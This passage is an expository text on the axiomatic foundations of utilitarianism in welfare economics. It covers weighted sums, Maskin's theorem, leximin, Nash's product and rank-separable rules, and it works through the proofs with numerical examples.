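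Subtracting v from both sides turns a comparison of u with v into a comparison of u − v with the zero list, 0 = (0, …, 0). The whole ordering is therefore determined by which lists of gains and losses are better than no change. Let S be the set of lists at least as good as 0, and T the set of lists worse than 0. Every list belongs to exactly one of them.

1. S is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Suppose a and b are in S, and let t be between 0 and 1. By unit comparability, ta and (1 − t)b are also at least as good as 0. Adding (1 − t)b to both sides of the first comparison shows that ta + (1 − t)b is at least as good as (1 − t)b, and hence at least as good as 0. A similar argument shows that T is convex.
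2. A flat surface can separate two convex sets that are non-empty and have no point in common. This is the separating hyperplane theorem. It gives us numbers λ₁, …, λₙ, not all zero, and a constant c such that Σ λᵢaᵢ is at least c for every list in S and at most c for every list in T.
3. The constant is zero. It cannot be positive, because 0 itself is in S. It cannot be negative, because T contains lists in which everyone loses an arbitrarily small amount.
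4. No weight is negative. By strong Pareto, S contains the list in which one person gains 1 and nobody else is affected, and the weighted sum of that list is the person's weight.
5. Suppose a has a positive weighted sum. Then a is not in T, so it is at least as good as 0. If it were only equally good, we could lower everyone's utility by so little that the weighted sum stayed positive. The new list would be worse than a, hence worse than 0, and would belong to T despite its positive sum. That is impossible, so a is strictly better than 0.

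If u has a higher weighted sum than v, then u − v has a positive one, so society prefers u.

Step 1 rescales utilities, but d'Aspremont and Gevers do not need this either. If a is at least as good as 0, then adding a to both sides shows that 2a is at least as good as a, and so at least as good as 0. Repeating this shows that every positive whole multiple of a is at least as good as 0. The same holds for positive fractions of a. For example, if half of a were worse than 0, then adding half of a to both sides would make a worse than half of a, and so worse than 0. Small changes that benefit everyone then extend the result to the remaining positive real multiples.

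For two people, d'Aspremont replaces the hyperplane with a more elementary argument. Consider changes in which Ann gains t and Ben loses 1 − t. Such a change is worse than no change at t = 0, where Ben loses 1 and Ann gains nothing, and better at t = 1, where Ann gains 1 and Ben loses nothing. Increasing t always makes the change better, so it switches from bad to good at a single point. If that point is t = 1/3, a gain of 1/3 for Ann offsets a loss of 2/3 for Ben, so Ann's weight is twice Ben's. D'Aspremont then adds the other people one at a time.

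### What one indifference reveals

Suppose society is indifferent between (3, 0) and (0, 6). If we subtract (0, 6) from both lists, (3, −6) is as good as (0, 0), so a gain of 3 for Ann offsets a loss of 6 for Ben. Therefore 3λ₁ = 6λ₂, so the weights are 2 and 1, up to a common factor.

The same indifference implies other ties. Dividing by 3 makes (1, −2) as good as (0, 0), and adding (4, 3) to both makes (5, 1) as good as (4, 3), each with a weighted sum of 11. Any two lists with the same weighted sum differ by a multiple of (1, −2), so society must be indifferent between them. With two people, one such indifference therefore determines the entire ordering.

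For three people we need two such comparisons. Suppose also that a gain of 3 for Ben offsets a loss of 1 for Cleo. Then Cleo's weight is three times Ben's, and the weights are (2, 1, 3). These two comparisons also determine how Ann's gains compare with Cleo's losses. Adding the changes (3, −6, 0) and (0, 6, −2) gives (3, 0, −2), so a gain of 3 for Ann must offset a loss of 2 for Cleo.

D'Aspremont turns this into an axiom. For any two people, he requires at least one case in which one of them gains, the other loses, nobody else is affected, and society is indifferent. He calls this condition weak anonymity, although it does not require the weights to be equal. Together with strong Pareto and unit comparability, it characterises weighted utilitarianism with positive weights among orderings of utility lists. Weak anonymity excludes dictators because a dictator's gain always outweighs other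 people's losses.

These results show that a few judgments about particular trade-offs commit society to all the others. For example, someone who regards (3, 0) and (0, 6) as equally good cannot also regard (30, 0) and (0, 50) as equally good, even if she thinks large gains and losses call for a different trade-off. The results do not establish what society's weights should be.

### Ties and lexical dictatorship

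Weak weighted utilitarianism leaves open how to rank options with equal weighted sums. The most extreme example is *lexical dictatorship*, which puts people in a fixed order and lets the first person who is not indifferent decide. If Ann comes before Ben, society prefers (1, 0) to (0, 100) because Ann does. Society also prefers (1, 5) to (1, 0) because Ann is indifferent and Ben prefers (1, 5).

This rule satisfies independence, strong Pareto and unit comparability. The only weights that fit it are (1, 0) and its multiples, since with any positive weight for Ben, a large enough gain for him would outweigh Ann's loss. With these weights, the utility vectors (1, 5) and (1, 0) have the same weighted sum, yet society prefers the first. Strong Pareto rules out zero weights if equal sums imply indifference, but not if another criterion may break ties.

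Ties can also be broken in somebody's favour when both weights are positive. D'Aspremont's argument for two people shows that there are exactly three possibilities for each ratio of positive weights: society is indifferent in all ties, always favours Ann, or always favours Ben. With weights 2 and 1, for example, the changes that keep the weighted sum the same are multiples of (1, −2), and unit comparability requires society to judge all positive multiples alike.

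If we strengthen unit comparability to non-comparability, only lexical dictatorship remains, which gives another proof of Arrow's theorem for utilities. Suppose the weights are 2 for Ann and 1 for Ben. A change of (1, −1) has a weighted sum of 1 and is an improvement. Under non-comparability, multiplying Ben's utilities by 3 must leave the social ranking unchanged. But the change becomes (1, −3), which has a weighted sum of −1 and is not an improvement. The same contradiction arises whenever two people have positive weights. Therefore only one person can have a positive weight, and society follows her strict preferences. If we hold her utility fixed and repeat the argument for everyone else, we find the next person in the order, and so on. With n people there are n! such rules, one for each order.

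D'Aspremont and Gevers also report a result by Ulrich Krause, who kept Pareto indifference but dropped the requirement that society respond positively to people's preferences. He found that there is still a fixed order of people, but some may have their preferences reversed and others may have no influence.

Continuity requires indifference between alternatives with equal weighted sums, since a tiny gain for someone with a positive weight would otherwise reverse a strict social ranking. Strong Pareto then makes every weight positive. Weak Pareto would still allow some weights to be zero, including a dictatorship that ignores everyone else even when the dictator is indifferent.

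Mongin finds this condition somewhat ad hoc because it applies directly to lists of utilities instead of following from properties of the alternatives and the functional. The condition is unnecessary if anonymity is assumed, because anonymity and unit comparability together imply continuity. Mongin considers anonymity conceptually essential to classical utilitarianism but thinks it has only a limited mathematical role in deriving that theory.

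| Added to independence, strong Pareto and unit comparability | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Weak weighted utilitarianism |
| Continuity | Weighted utilitarianism with positive weights |
| For every two people, one indifference between a gain for one and a loss for the other | Weighted utilitarianism with positive weights |
| Anonymity | Equal-weight utilitarianism |
| Non-comparability | Lexical dictatorship |

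### Sums and products

Economists often study social welfare and bargaining together. Chapter 22 of Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green's graduate textbook *Microeconomic Theory* (1995) presents axiomatic bargaining in the context of welfare economics, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*. The best-known bargaining rule, which John Nash proposed in 1950, ranks outcomes by the product of people's gains over what they would get if negotiations failed.

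D'Aspremont and Gevers derive this product and the weighted sum from nearly the same axioms. Consider a continuous ordering of utility lists that satisfies strong Pareto. If separate shifts in people's utilities never change the ordering, it ranks lists by a weighted sum. Now suppose instead that utilities are always positive, with zero representing failed negotiations, and that separate rescalings never change the ordering. Then it ranks lists by the product of the utilities, each raised to a fixed positive power:

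u₁^λ₁ × u₂^λ₂ × … × uₙ^λₙ.

The second result follows from the first by taking logarithms. Multiplying someone's utility by b adds log b to its logarithm, so rescaling utilities shifts their logarithms. The ordering must therefore rank lists by a weighted sum of logarithms, which is the logarithm of the product.

The lists from Milnor's proof, (1, 5, 6) and (2, 3, 7), have products of 30 and 42, so Nash's rule ranks the second higher although their sums are equal. Doubling the third person's utilities changes the products to 60 and 84 and preserves their order. Adding 4 to the first person's original utilities changes the products to 150 and 126, which reverses the order. Nash's rule therefore requires a meaningful zero for each person but not units that are comparable between people, while the sum requires comparable units but no zero.

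### Weights and units

Ann's weight of 2 came from the indifference between (3, 0) and (0, 6). Someone who measured her utility in units half as large would describe the same two alternatives as (6, 0) and (0, 6), and would conclude that Ann and Ben have equal weights. In general,

λᵢuᵢ = (λᵢ/c)(cuᵢ) for every positive c,

so multiplying a person's utilities by c in every profile and dividing her weight by c leaves the social ranking unchanged. Every weighted utilitarian rule with positive weights is equal-weight utilitarianism for some choice of units.

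Anonymity therefore makes the weights equal only for the utility numbers supplied. The rule that gives Ann and Ben equal weight after the change of units satisfies anonymity on the new numbers and violates it on the old ones, although it ranks the actual alternatives the same way in both cases.

The choice of units can make a large practical difference. D'Aspremont and Gevers mention as an attractive feature of utilitarianism that it gives equal incomes to people who differ only in name, if the marginal utility of income diminishes. Suppose Ann and Ben share an income of 100 and each has a utility equal to the square root of their own income. The sum is highest when each gets 50. If we double Ann's utility numbers, the sum is highest when her income is four times Ben's, so she gets 80 and he gets 20. Anonymity doesn't determine which set of numbers to use. The assumption that Ann and Ben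 differ only in name does, but only because it already includes the assumption that equal incomes give them equal utility gains.

Even if units are arbitrary, rescaling each person's utility separately to make the weights equal is legitimate only if an axiom makes the social ranking independent of such rescaling. Mongin objects to this rescaling in arguments that start from a single profile, where no such axiom can be stated. Such an axiom can be stated with many profiles, but adding it to unit comparability gives non-comparability, and dictatorship returns. We therefore have to choose the units before applying the theorem and keep them the same in all profiles. If Ann's numbers double from one profile to the next, equal-weight utilitarianism gives her interests twice the influence, whether her stakes have doubled or only the unit has changed. The second case worries Morreau and Weymark.

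The weights in Nash's product are exponents, and unlike the weights in a sum, their meaning does not depend on the units of utility. Doubling all of Ann's utilities multiplies every product by the same number, which changes no ranking and so cannot make up for a smaller exponent. Anonymity therefore makes the exponents equal whatever units we use. The contentious choice for the product is where to put each person's zero.

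### Indifference to the distribution of utility

Many critics reject equal-weight utilitarianism because it takes no account of how utility is distributed. D'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledged in 1977 that this indifference to distribution is inherent in unit comparability.

A two-person case shows how strong the axiom is. Suppose society prefers the equal distribution (5, 5) to (0, 10). Adding 5 to Ann's utilities and subtracting 5 from Ben's turns these into (10, 0) and (5, 5), so by unit comparability society must also prefer (10, 0) to (5, 5). Society can therefore prefer equality to the distribution that favours Ben only if it prefers the distribution that favours Ann to equality. This argument uses neither anonymity nor a Pareto condition. Adding anonymity makes (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally good, so society must be indifferent between all three distributions.

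More generally, the two axioms together imply that taking some utility from one person and giving the same amount to another makes the outcome neither better nor worse, even if the first person is the worst off. Blackorby and his co-authors call this property "incremental equity". D'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that many people will find it appealing as a principle of equity.

Utilitarians can still care about inequality of income. If each person's utility rises with income at a diminishing rate, transferring money from rich to poor can increase the sum of utilities, and a more sharply curved utility function supports more redistribution. But this makes equality valuable only as a means to a larger sum. It does not accommodate the view that a gain in utility matters more when it goes to a person whose utility is low.

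Whether the objection succeeds depends on why we accept unit comparability. One reason is that we may be able to compare people's gains but not their levels of well-being. Then we have no grounds for calling (5, 5) an equal distribution, since the zero points of the two scales are arbitrary. The survey by d'Aspremont and Gevers recommends the axiom to people who want to assume as little interpersonal comparability as possible. But if we can tell who is worse off, accepting the axiom means ignoring something we know, which requires an ethical justification. D'Aspremont suggests that the axiom may be too restrictive for questions about poverty or population size.

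A narrower version of the axiom allows a concern with distribution. In their survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers sort each list from worst off to best off, and allow different shifts at different positions only if the shifts do not decrease from one position to the next. With continuity, weak Pareto and anonymity, this yields a weighted sum in which the weights belong to positions instead of people. For example, if the worst-off person's utility counts three times and everyone else's counts once, (1, 5, 6) scores 14 and (2, 3, 7) scores 16. Milnor's proof no longer works because its first subtraction produces (0, 2, 0), which is not in ascending order. The unrestricted axiom therefore excludes a concern with distribution because it allows shifts that change who is better off than whom.

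Mongin defends unit comparability against a different charge, Eric Maskin's complaint that it is arbitrary. It is the strongest invariance condition in d'Aspremont's list that weighted sums satisfy. The next stronger condition, non-comparability, leads to dictatorship. Mongin therefore calls unit comparability a "borderline axiom" and thinks this may be enough to give it a special status in utilitarian theory.

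This is a reasonable answer to someone who asks why utilitarians should single out this condition. It is less persuasive to someone who has yet to decide between utilitarianism and leximin. Leximin also avoids dictatorship, and its social ranking stays the same when the same increasing transformation is applied to everyone's utilities. Weighted sums with two or more positive weights violate this invariance condition, which is neither stronger nor weaker than unit comparability, since it preserves comparisons of levels and discards comparisons of gains. Leximin and equal-weight utilitarianism both satisfy independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, so in this framework the choice between them depends on whether society should use comparisons of gains or comparisons of levels.

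## Weighted sums when utility levels can also be compared

Unit comparability excludes leximin from the start, because it does not allow comparisons of who is worse off. Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (1978), considered this a somewhat arbitrary basis for utilitarianism and instead assumed full comparability, which allows comparisons of both gains and levels. Leximin also satisfies full comparability, and Hammond had already characterised it under that assumption, so the two rules could now be compared on equal terms.

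Because full comparability is the weaker condition, Maskin also needs continuity and *separability*, which he calls "elimination of indifferent individuals". Separability requires two profiles to have the same social ranking if they agree for some group of people and everyone else is indifferent among all the alternatives in each profile, though perhaps at different levels. Given welfarism, the social ranking of two lists of utilities then doesn't depend on the utility level of anyone who has the same utility in both.

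D'Aspremont and Gevers note that separability lets society avoid settling exactly who its members are, as long as it includes everyone with a stake, much as independence lets it avoid settling exactly which alternatives exist. They also observe that unit comparability implies separability, because each person's utilities can be shifted separately, which can move an indifferent person from any level to any other. The 1977 theorem on unit comparability therefore did not need separability as an extra axiom.

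Maskin's theorem is that equal-weight utilitarianism is the only functional that satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, continuity and full comparability when there are at least three alternatives and the domain is all bounded utility profiles. He states it for any number of people, but it fails for two.

### From an ordering to a sum of functions

The welfarism theorem shows that independence and strong Pareto together reduce the functional to an ordering of utility lists. Continuity then implies that some continuous function h represents this ordering, so one list ranks above another exactly when its value of h is higher.

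Separability splits h into one contribution from each person. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that if an ordering is continuous and separable, and at least three people can affect it, there are continuous functions g₁, …, gₙ such that u ranks at least as high as v exactly when

Σ gᵢ(uᵢ) ≥ Σ gᵢ(vᵢ).

These functions are unique up to a common rescaling and a separate shift of each. Debreu's theorem comes from the theory of individual decisions, and Balasubramanian (2015), in *On weighted utilitarianism and an application*, credits Maskin with first seeing its use here.

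The idea behind the theorem is to measure value by social indifference. We first choose a small gain for Ann and call its value one unit. Any gain for Ben that society considers equally good is also worth one unit, and so is Ann's next gain if it is as good as Ben's. Repeating this marks off equal steps along everyone's utility scale, and smaller units fill in the gaps. The hard part is showing that different ways of marking off the steps agree, which requires a third person.

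If we shift the functions so that gᵢ(0) = 0 for everyone, anonymity makes them all the same. By anonymity, (t, 0, 0) and (0, t, 0) are equally good, so g₁(t) = g₂(t) for every t. Strong Pareto makes the common function g increasing.

The result so far is transformed utilitarianism, derived without using any comparability condition, and g may still be concave and so favour equality. Raschka (2024), in *Essays in Welfare Economics*, shows that separability for a single pair of people is enough for this result, provided that society never values a gain less because its recipient starts from a lower level. Those two people might live on their own planet with no contact with the others, which makes it especially hard to see why the others' utilities should matter.

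### Why the function must be linear

We can scale g so that g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. By continuity, some number m between 0 and 1 has g(m) = 1/2. Society is then indifferent between (m, m, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Now choose any two numbers a > b, and rescale and shift all utilities so that 0 becomes b and 1 becomes a. Full comparability preserves the indifference, which gives

2g(b + (a − b)m) = g(a) + g(b).

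In other words, if we go a fraction m of the way from b to a, we always reach the point whose value is halfway between theirs. It remains to show that m is 1/2. Three choices of a and b are enough:

| b | a | Point reached | Value of g there | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 1 | 2m − m² | (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4 | |
| 0 | 2 − m | 2m − m² | g(2 − m)/2 | g(2 − m) = 3/2 |
| m | 2 − m | 3m − 2m² | (1/2 + 3/2)/2 = 1 | 3m − 2m² = 1 |

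The last consequence holds because g is increasing and g(1) = 1. The equation has solutions 1 and 1/2, and m is less than 1, so m = 1/2. Maskin derives the same equation using one more point, 1 + m − m².

We now have the midpoint equation

g((a + b)/2) = (g(a) + g(b))/2.

It gives g(1/2) = 1/2, then g(1/4) = 1/4 and g(3/4) = 3/4, and so on for all fractions whose denominator is a power of 2. Setting a = 2 and b = 0 gives g(2) = 2, and similar steps cover larger and negative numbers. Because g is continuous, g(t) = t for every t, so society ranks lists by the plain sum.

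The proof needs both common shifts and common rescalings. The function g(t) = −e⁻ᵗ survives shifts, because adding a constant to everyone's utility multiplies every total by the same number. But it does not survive rescaling. It ranks (1, 1) above (0, 3), yet it ranks (0.1, 0.1) below (0, 0.3). The cube root survives rescaling but not shifts: it ranks (1, 1) above (0, 7), yet it ranks (11, 11) below (10, 17). (A third person with the same utility in both lists makes no difference to these comparisons.)

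With three or more people, dropping an axiom lets in other rules:

| Axiom dropped | A rule that satisfies the others |
|---|---|
| Strong Pareto, keeping Pareto indifference | Indifference between all alternatives |
| Anonymity | A sum with weights 1, 1 and 2 for Ann, Ben and Cleo |
| Separability | A sum with weights 3, 2 and 1 from the lowest utility to the highest |
| Continuity | Leximin |
| Full comparability | The sum of −e⁻ᵗ over everybody's utilities |

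### Why two people are not enough

Suppose that society consists of Ann and Ben and ranks lists of their utilities by twice the lower utility plus the higher one. Then (4, 4) scores 12 and (0, 9) scores 9, so society prefers (4, 4) although its sum is smaller.

This rule satisfies all of Maskin's axioms. The score is continuous, stays the same if people swap utilities, and rises whenever anyone gains. If we multiply all utilities by a positive number b and add a, a score of s becomes bs + 3a, so the scores keep their order. Separability adds no requirement here, because if Ben is indifferent among all the alternatives, strong Pareto already requires society to follow Ann's preferences.

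The proof breaks down at Debreu's theorem. Under this rule (0, 3) ties with (1, 1), since both score 3, and (1, 5) ties with (2, 3), since both score 7. If a sum of functions represented the ordering, we would have

g₁(0) + g₂(3) = g₁(1) + g₂(1)

g₁(1) + g₂(5) = g₁(2) + g₂(3).

Adding these equations and cancelling gives g₁(0) + g₂(5) = g₁(2) + g₂(1), so (0, 5) would have to tie with (2, 1), but their scores are 5 and 4.

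A third person rules out such cases. Suppose that Ann and Ben's first two ties hold whatever Cleo's utility is. Choose t so that raising Cleo from 0 to t is exactly as good as raising Ben from 1 to 3. (If no gain for Cleo is large enough, we can start with smaller changes, for which continuity guarantees a suitable t.) Then:

1. (0, 1, t) ties with (0, 3, 0), by the choice of t.
2. (0, 3, 0) ties with (1, 1, 0), by the first tie. So (0, 1, t) ties with (1, 1, 0).
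3. Ben has 1 in both of these lists. By separability he could have 5 instead, so (0, 5, t) ties with (1, 5, 0).
4. (1, 5, 0) ties with (2, 3, 0), by the second tie.
5. (2, 3, 0) ties with (2, 1, t), by the choice of t.

So (0, 5, t) ties with (2, 1, t). By separability, Ann and Ben's lists (0, 5) and (2, 1) tie whatever Cleo's utility is, as they must if a sum of functions represents the ranking.

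For two people, we can describe all the rules that satisfy the axioms. By continuity and strong Pareto, (0, 1) is as good as some equal list (m, m), with m between 0 and 1. Full comparability then makes any list as good as one in which both people have

low + m(high − low) = (1 − m) × low + m × high.

Every m strictly between 0 and 1 gives a rule that meets the axioms. The counterexample has m = 1/3, and the plain sum has m = 1/2. D'Aspremont and Gevers give a more general version without anonymity, in which the weights may also depend on which of the two people is worse off.

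If the axioms hold for Ann, Ben and Cleo together, separability and anonymity require one such two-person rule to govern every pair of them. Suppose that it counts gains for the worse-off of two people k times as much as gains for the better-off. Let Ann have the lowest utility, Ben the middle one and Cleo the highest, and consider changes too small to alter this order. A gain of 1 for Ann offsets a loss of k for Ben, and a gain of k for Ben offsets a loss of k² for Cleo, so a gain of 1 for Ann offsets a loss of k² for Cleo. But under the rule for Ann and Cleo, it offsets a loss of k. Hence k² = k, and since k is positive, k = 1. Every pair's utilities therefore add up, which proves the theorem for three or more people without using Debreu's theorem.

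The obvious three-person version of the counterexample gives weights of 3, 2 and 1 from the lowest utility to the highest. If Cleo has 0, Ann and Ben's lists (1, 4) and (2, 2) tie, because both give a total of 6. If Cleo has 10, the totals are 21 and 20, so her utility affects the ranking even though it is the same in both alternatives. This happens because the weights for the other two are 2 and 1 when Cleo is at the bottom but 3 and 2 when she is at the top. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 avoid this failure because the ratio is 2 to 1 in both cases. But if Cleo has 3, she comes between Ann and Ben in the first alternative, and the totals are 14 and 15, so the two alternatives no longer tie.

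Later authors do assume at least three people. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980) do so when they restate Maskin's result in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, and so does Balasubramanian. D'Aspremont and Gevers come closest to explaining the assumption when they remark, about a related theorem, that separability "loses its bite" with two people and reduces to strong Pareto. They all treat the restriction as a background assumption rather than a correction of Maskin.

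### Dropping anonymity

Without anonymity, the remaining axioms characterise weighted utilitarianism with positive weights. Blackorby and colleagues already stated this in 1980. Balasubramanian gives a direct proof that, like Maskin's, starts from Debreu's sum of functions.

This time g₁ and g₂ may differ. There is still an m between 0 and 1 for which (m, m, 0) ties with (1, 0, 0), though m need not have half the value of 1 for either person. Full comparability yields two further ties:

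- (2m − m², 2m − m², m) with (1, m, m);
- (2m − m², 2m − m², 0) with (2 − m, 0, 0).

By separability, we can ignore Cleo. Ann and Ben's utilities on the left are the same in both ties, so (1, m) is as good as (2 − m, 0). We also know that (m, m) is as good as (1, 0). In both cases, Ben falls from m to 0. Ann makes up for this by rising from m to 1 in one case and from 1 to 2 − m in the other, so her two gains have the same value:

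g₁(1) − g₁(m) = g₁(2 − m) − g₁(1).

The points m and 2 − m lie equally far below and above 1. A common rescaling and shift can turn m, 1 and 2 − m into x − t, x and x + t for any x and any positive t. So g₁(x) is always the average of g₁(x − t) and g₁(x + t). This is the midpoint equation again, so g₁ must be linear. The same argument applies to everyone else, and the slopes of the functions are the weights.

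Balasubramanian applies the averaging property only to arbitrarily small values of t, and therefore needs a further argument modelled on the theory of harmonic functions. Since the property holds for every t, continuity is enough without that argument. Two equations in the published proof omit a term for Ben's value at the shifted zero point, but the term cancels, so the conclusion still holds.

m gives the ratio of the weights, because a tie between (m, m, 0) and (1, 0, 0) means m = λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). For example, if Ann's weight is 2 and Ben's is 1, m is 2/3.

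Balasubramanian shows that the other axioms already imply d'Aspremont's substitute for anonymity, which requires that for any two people, some gain for one exactly offsets some loss for the other. Ann's and Ben's functions are continuous and increasing, so a small enough gain for either has the same value as some loss for the other.

The theorem leaves the weights open. Balasubramanian regards this as an advantage, because a planner can use them to express views about how much different individuals matter. But unequal weights require more justification here than under unit comparability, where they could merely reflect the choice of units. If levels are comparable, doubling only Ann's numbers may make her appear better off than Ben when she is worse off. So when the scales are comparable, a weight of 2 for Ann means that society counts her gains twice as much as equal gains for Ben.

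### Dropping continuity

Dropping continuity while keeping anonymity allows leximin. For every positive ε, leximin ranks (ε, 1) above (0, 10) because the worst-off person is better off. But when ε is 0, the worst-off people are equally badly off, so leximin compares the better-off people and ranks (0, 1) below (0, 10). Maximin is continuous, but it violates strong Pareto because it treats (0, 1) and (0, 10) as equally good.

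In *Leximin and utilitarian rules* (1978), Deschamps and Gevers determined what else becomes possible. For three or more people, independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and full comparability leave only three kinds of rule:

- leximin;
- *leximax*, which gives priority to the best-off person and considers the others only to break ties;
- weak weighted utilitarianism with equal weights, which leaves open how to rank alternatives with equal sums.

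In the version reported by d'Aspremont and Gevers, d'Aspremont's requirement about offsetting gains and losses replaces anonymity, and the sum may then have unequal positive weights. The two original papers prove the theorem in some twenty pages, but the argument about exchange rates makes it plausible. Suppose that Ann is worse off than Ben, who is worse off than Cleo, and that a gain for the worse-off of any two people counts k times as much as a gain for the better-off. A gain for Ann then counts k times as much as one for Cleo when the two are compared directly, but k² times as much when they are compared through Ben. So k² must equal k, and k must be 1, 0 or, in a sense, infinity. Leximax corresponds to 0 and leximin to infinity, since absolute priority for Ann over Ben and for Ben over Cleo gives Ann absolute priority over Cleo.

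Many people would prefer something in between, where a gain matters more if it goes to someone badly off, but a tiny gain for the worst-off person does not justify a loss of any size to everybody else. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty?*, regards the theorem as a kind of impossibility result for this reason. Distribution can affect a ranking by sums only when the sums are tied. For example, a society that maximises the sum and uses leximin to break ties would prefer (5, 5, 5) to (0, 5, 10), but it would prefer (0, 5, 10.001) to both.

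Further axioms can single out one of the three kinds. A very weak equity condition excludes leximax. It requires only that society accept at least one change that benefits a worse-off person at the expense of a better-off one, keeps the two in the same order and affects nobody else. If the social ranking must also stay the same under every common increasing transformation of utilities, only leximin remains. Continuity instead excludes both leximin and leximax, and makes alternatives with equal sums equally good.

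Maskin therefore presents continuity as the axiom that distinguishes utilitarianism from leximin when both gains and levels are comparable. Both rules satisfy all his other axioms. Leximin also satisfies a strong equity axiom of Hammond's, which utilitarianism violates. Hammond's axiom applies when a change makes a worse-off person better off and a better-off person worse off, without reversing their order or affecting anyone else. It requires society to consider the result at least as good, whatever the sizes of the gain and the loss. For example, society must consider (1, 2) at least as good as (0, 100), although the move to (1, 2) gives one person 1 and takes 98 from the other.

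Maskin defends continuity by arguing that if everyone finds two alternatives almost equally desirable, the two should compare with other alternatives in almost the same way. D'Aspremont and Gevers add that continuity reduces worry about small errors in measuring utility. This is a good argument against leximin, under which a tiny error about the worst-off person can override enormous differences for everyone else. But it doesn't rule out the sum of cube roots, which is continuous and also gives priority to the worse-off, at least among people with positive utilities. Full comparability excludes that rule. Balasubramanian welcomes Maskin's theorem for showing that the contrast with leximin depends on continuity rather than on information, but this is true only of leximin, not of more moderate alternatives to the sum.

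### Relaxing separability

Another way to allow moderate priority is to weaken separability. Udo Ebert did so in 1988 by restricting it to positions in the order from worst off to best off. Suppose two sorted lists have the same utility in some position, say the highest. Under *rank-separability*, changing that utility by the same amount in both lists does not affect how they compare, as long as it remains the highest. For example, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, (1, 4, 10) ranks above (2, 2, 10) by 21 to 20, and if Cleo's 10 becomes 20 in both, the first list still ranks higher, by 31 to 30. But if Cleo's 10 becomes 0, it moves to the bottom of both lists, and rank-separability no longer applies.

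Ebert's theorem states that strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity, full comparability and rank-separability characterise the weighted sums of utilities whose positive weights are attached to positions in the ranking from worst off to best off. The proof follows the earlier plan. Anonymity lets us sort every list of utilities, Debreu's theorem gives a function for each position, and full comparability makes these functions linear, since a common rescaling and shift never changes anyone's position. Ebert assumed at least three people in order to apply Debreu's theorem, but d'Aspremont and Gevers note that the result also holds for two. The rule that disproves Maskin's theorem for two people therefore belongs to Ebert's family.

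Suppose we require that transferring utility from a better-off to a worse-off person never makes things worse, as long as everyone keeps the same position. Then the weights cannot increase from the bottom position to the top. The weighted sums that meet this requirement form the *generalised Gini* family, which includes the plain sum and has maximin as a limiting case.

Balasubramanian finds rank-separability "rather bizarre" as a moral principle, while Sakamoto counts it among the plausible axioms. Whether Cleo's utility should affect a choice that makes no difference to her depends on why inequality matters. If it matters because people are badly off in absolute terms, her utility should be irrelevant. If relative position matters in itself, it is reasonable to count her utility, because it helps determine who is worst off.

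Sakamoto also considers what happens without any form of separability. Strong Pareto and continuity ensure that every list u is exactly as good as a list in which everyone has the same utility, φ(u). By full comparability, rescaling and shifting everyone's utilities does the same to this equivalent utility:

φ(a + bu) = a + bφ(u) for every positive b.

This extends the idea behind all the two-person rules to any number of people. Wherever φ is differentiable, Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions implies that φ(u) = Σ wᵢ(u)uᵢ, where the weight wᵢ(u) is the rate at which φ rises with person i's utility. Sakamoto calls this weighted utilitarianism with variable weights.

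An example due to Roberts subtracts a penalty for inequality from the average utility ū:

φ(u) = (1/n)[Σ uᵢ − √(Σ (uᵢ − ū)²)].

The lists (1, 5, 6) and (2, 3, 7) both have φ = 2.75, so they are equally good. The weights are about 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16 in the first list, but 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07 in the second. When Ben's utility falls from 5 to 3, his weight rises by about three quarters.

The name "weighted utilitarianism" is rather misleading for such rules, because their weights are the slopes of a function that may respond to inequality in many ways. Full comparability, strong Pareto and continuity therefore imply much less than a weighted sum with constant weights. D'Aspremont and Gevers speak of "an embarrassment of riches" even after adding a convexity condition, under which moving part of the way from one list towards a better one never makes things worse. The remaining rules are those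 that evaluate each list by the lowest weighted sum that any weighting in a fixed set gives. Such a rule is weighted utilitarianism if the set contains only one weighting, and maximin if it contains every possible weighting.

### Misery thresholds and the case against full comparability

Full comparability prevents society from giving any absolute level of utility a special role. Maskin cites Sen's suggestion that there may be such a level, below which "misery dominates". He admits that it may seem strange to regard full comparability as restrictive, since it allows society to compare both gains and levels.

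Suppose that this point is 0 and that society counts utility below it double. Society then prefers (2, 9) to (5, 5), because the sums are 11 and 10. If we subtract 6 from everyone's utility, the lists become (−4, 3) and (−1, −1). With negative utilities doubled, the totals are −5 and −4, so society prefers the equal list. This rule satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and continuity, but full comparability rules it out because the common shift reverses the social ranking.

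Blackorby and colleagues argue that Maskin's restriction on information is arbitrary, although he set out to avoid an arbitrary restriction. If all the numerical information is meaningful, separability and symmetry lead only to a sum of transformed utilities. To get the plain sum, one must also discard information that may be morally relevant, and they see no compelling reason to discard exactly this much. They add that people who evaluate society presumably know more about their own utility than about other people's, so a realistic restriction would vary between observers.

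Raschka holds that full comparability in this role is a substantive claim about value that prioritarians should reject. Prioritarians believe that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose they consider (2, −1) exactly as good as (0, 0), so a gain of 2 for Ann makes up for a loss of 1 for Ben. Under full comparability, doubling all the utilities preserves the ranking, so (4, −2) is also as good as (0, 0), and therefore as good as (2, −1). This means that when Ann is already at 2 and Ben at −1, another gain of 2 for her still makes up for another loss of 1 for him. On the prioritarian view it should no longer be enough, because Ann is now better off and Ben is worse off.

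Sakamoto takes Morreau and Weymark's distinction between real changes and changes of scale and applies it to incomes. Anyone who ranks ($1, $5, $10) against ($2, $3, $5) must rank ($11 million, $15 million, $20 million) against ($12 million, $13 million, $15 million) in the same way, although nobody is poor in the second pair.

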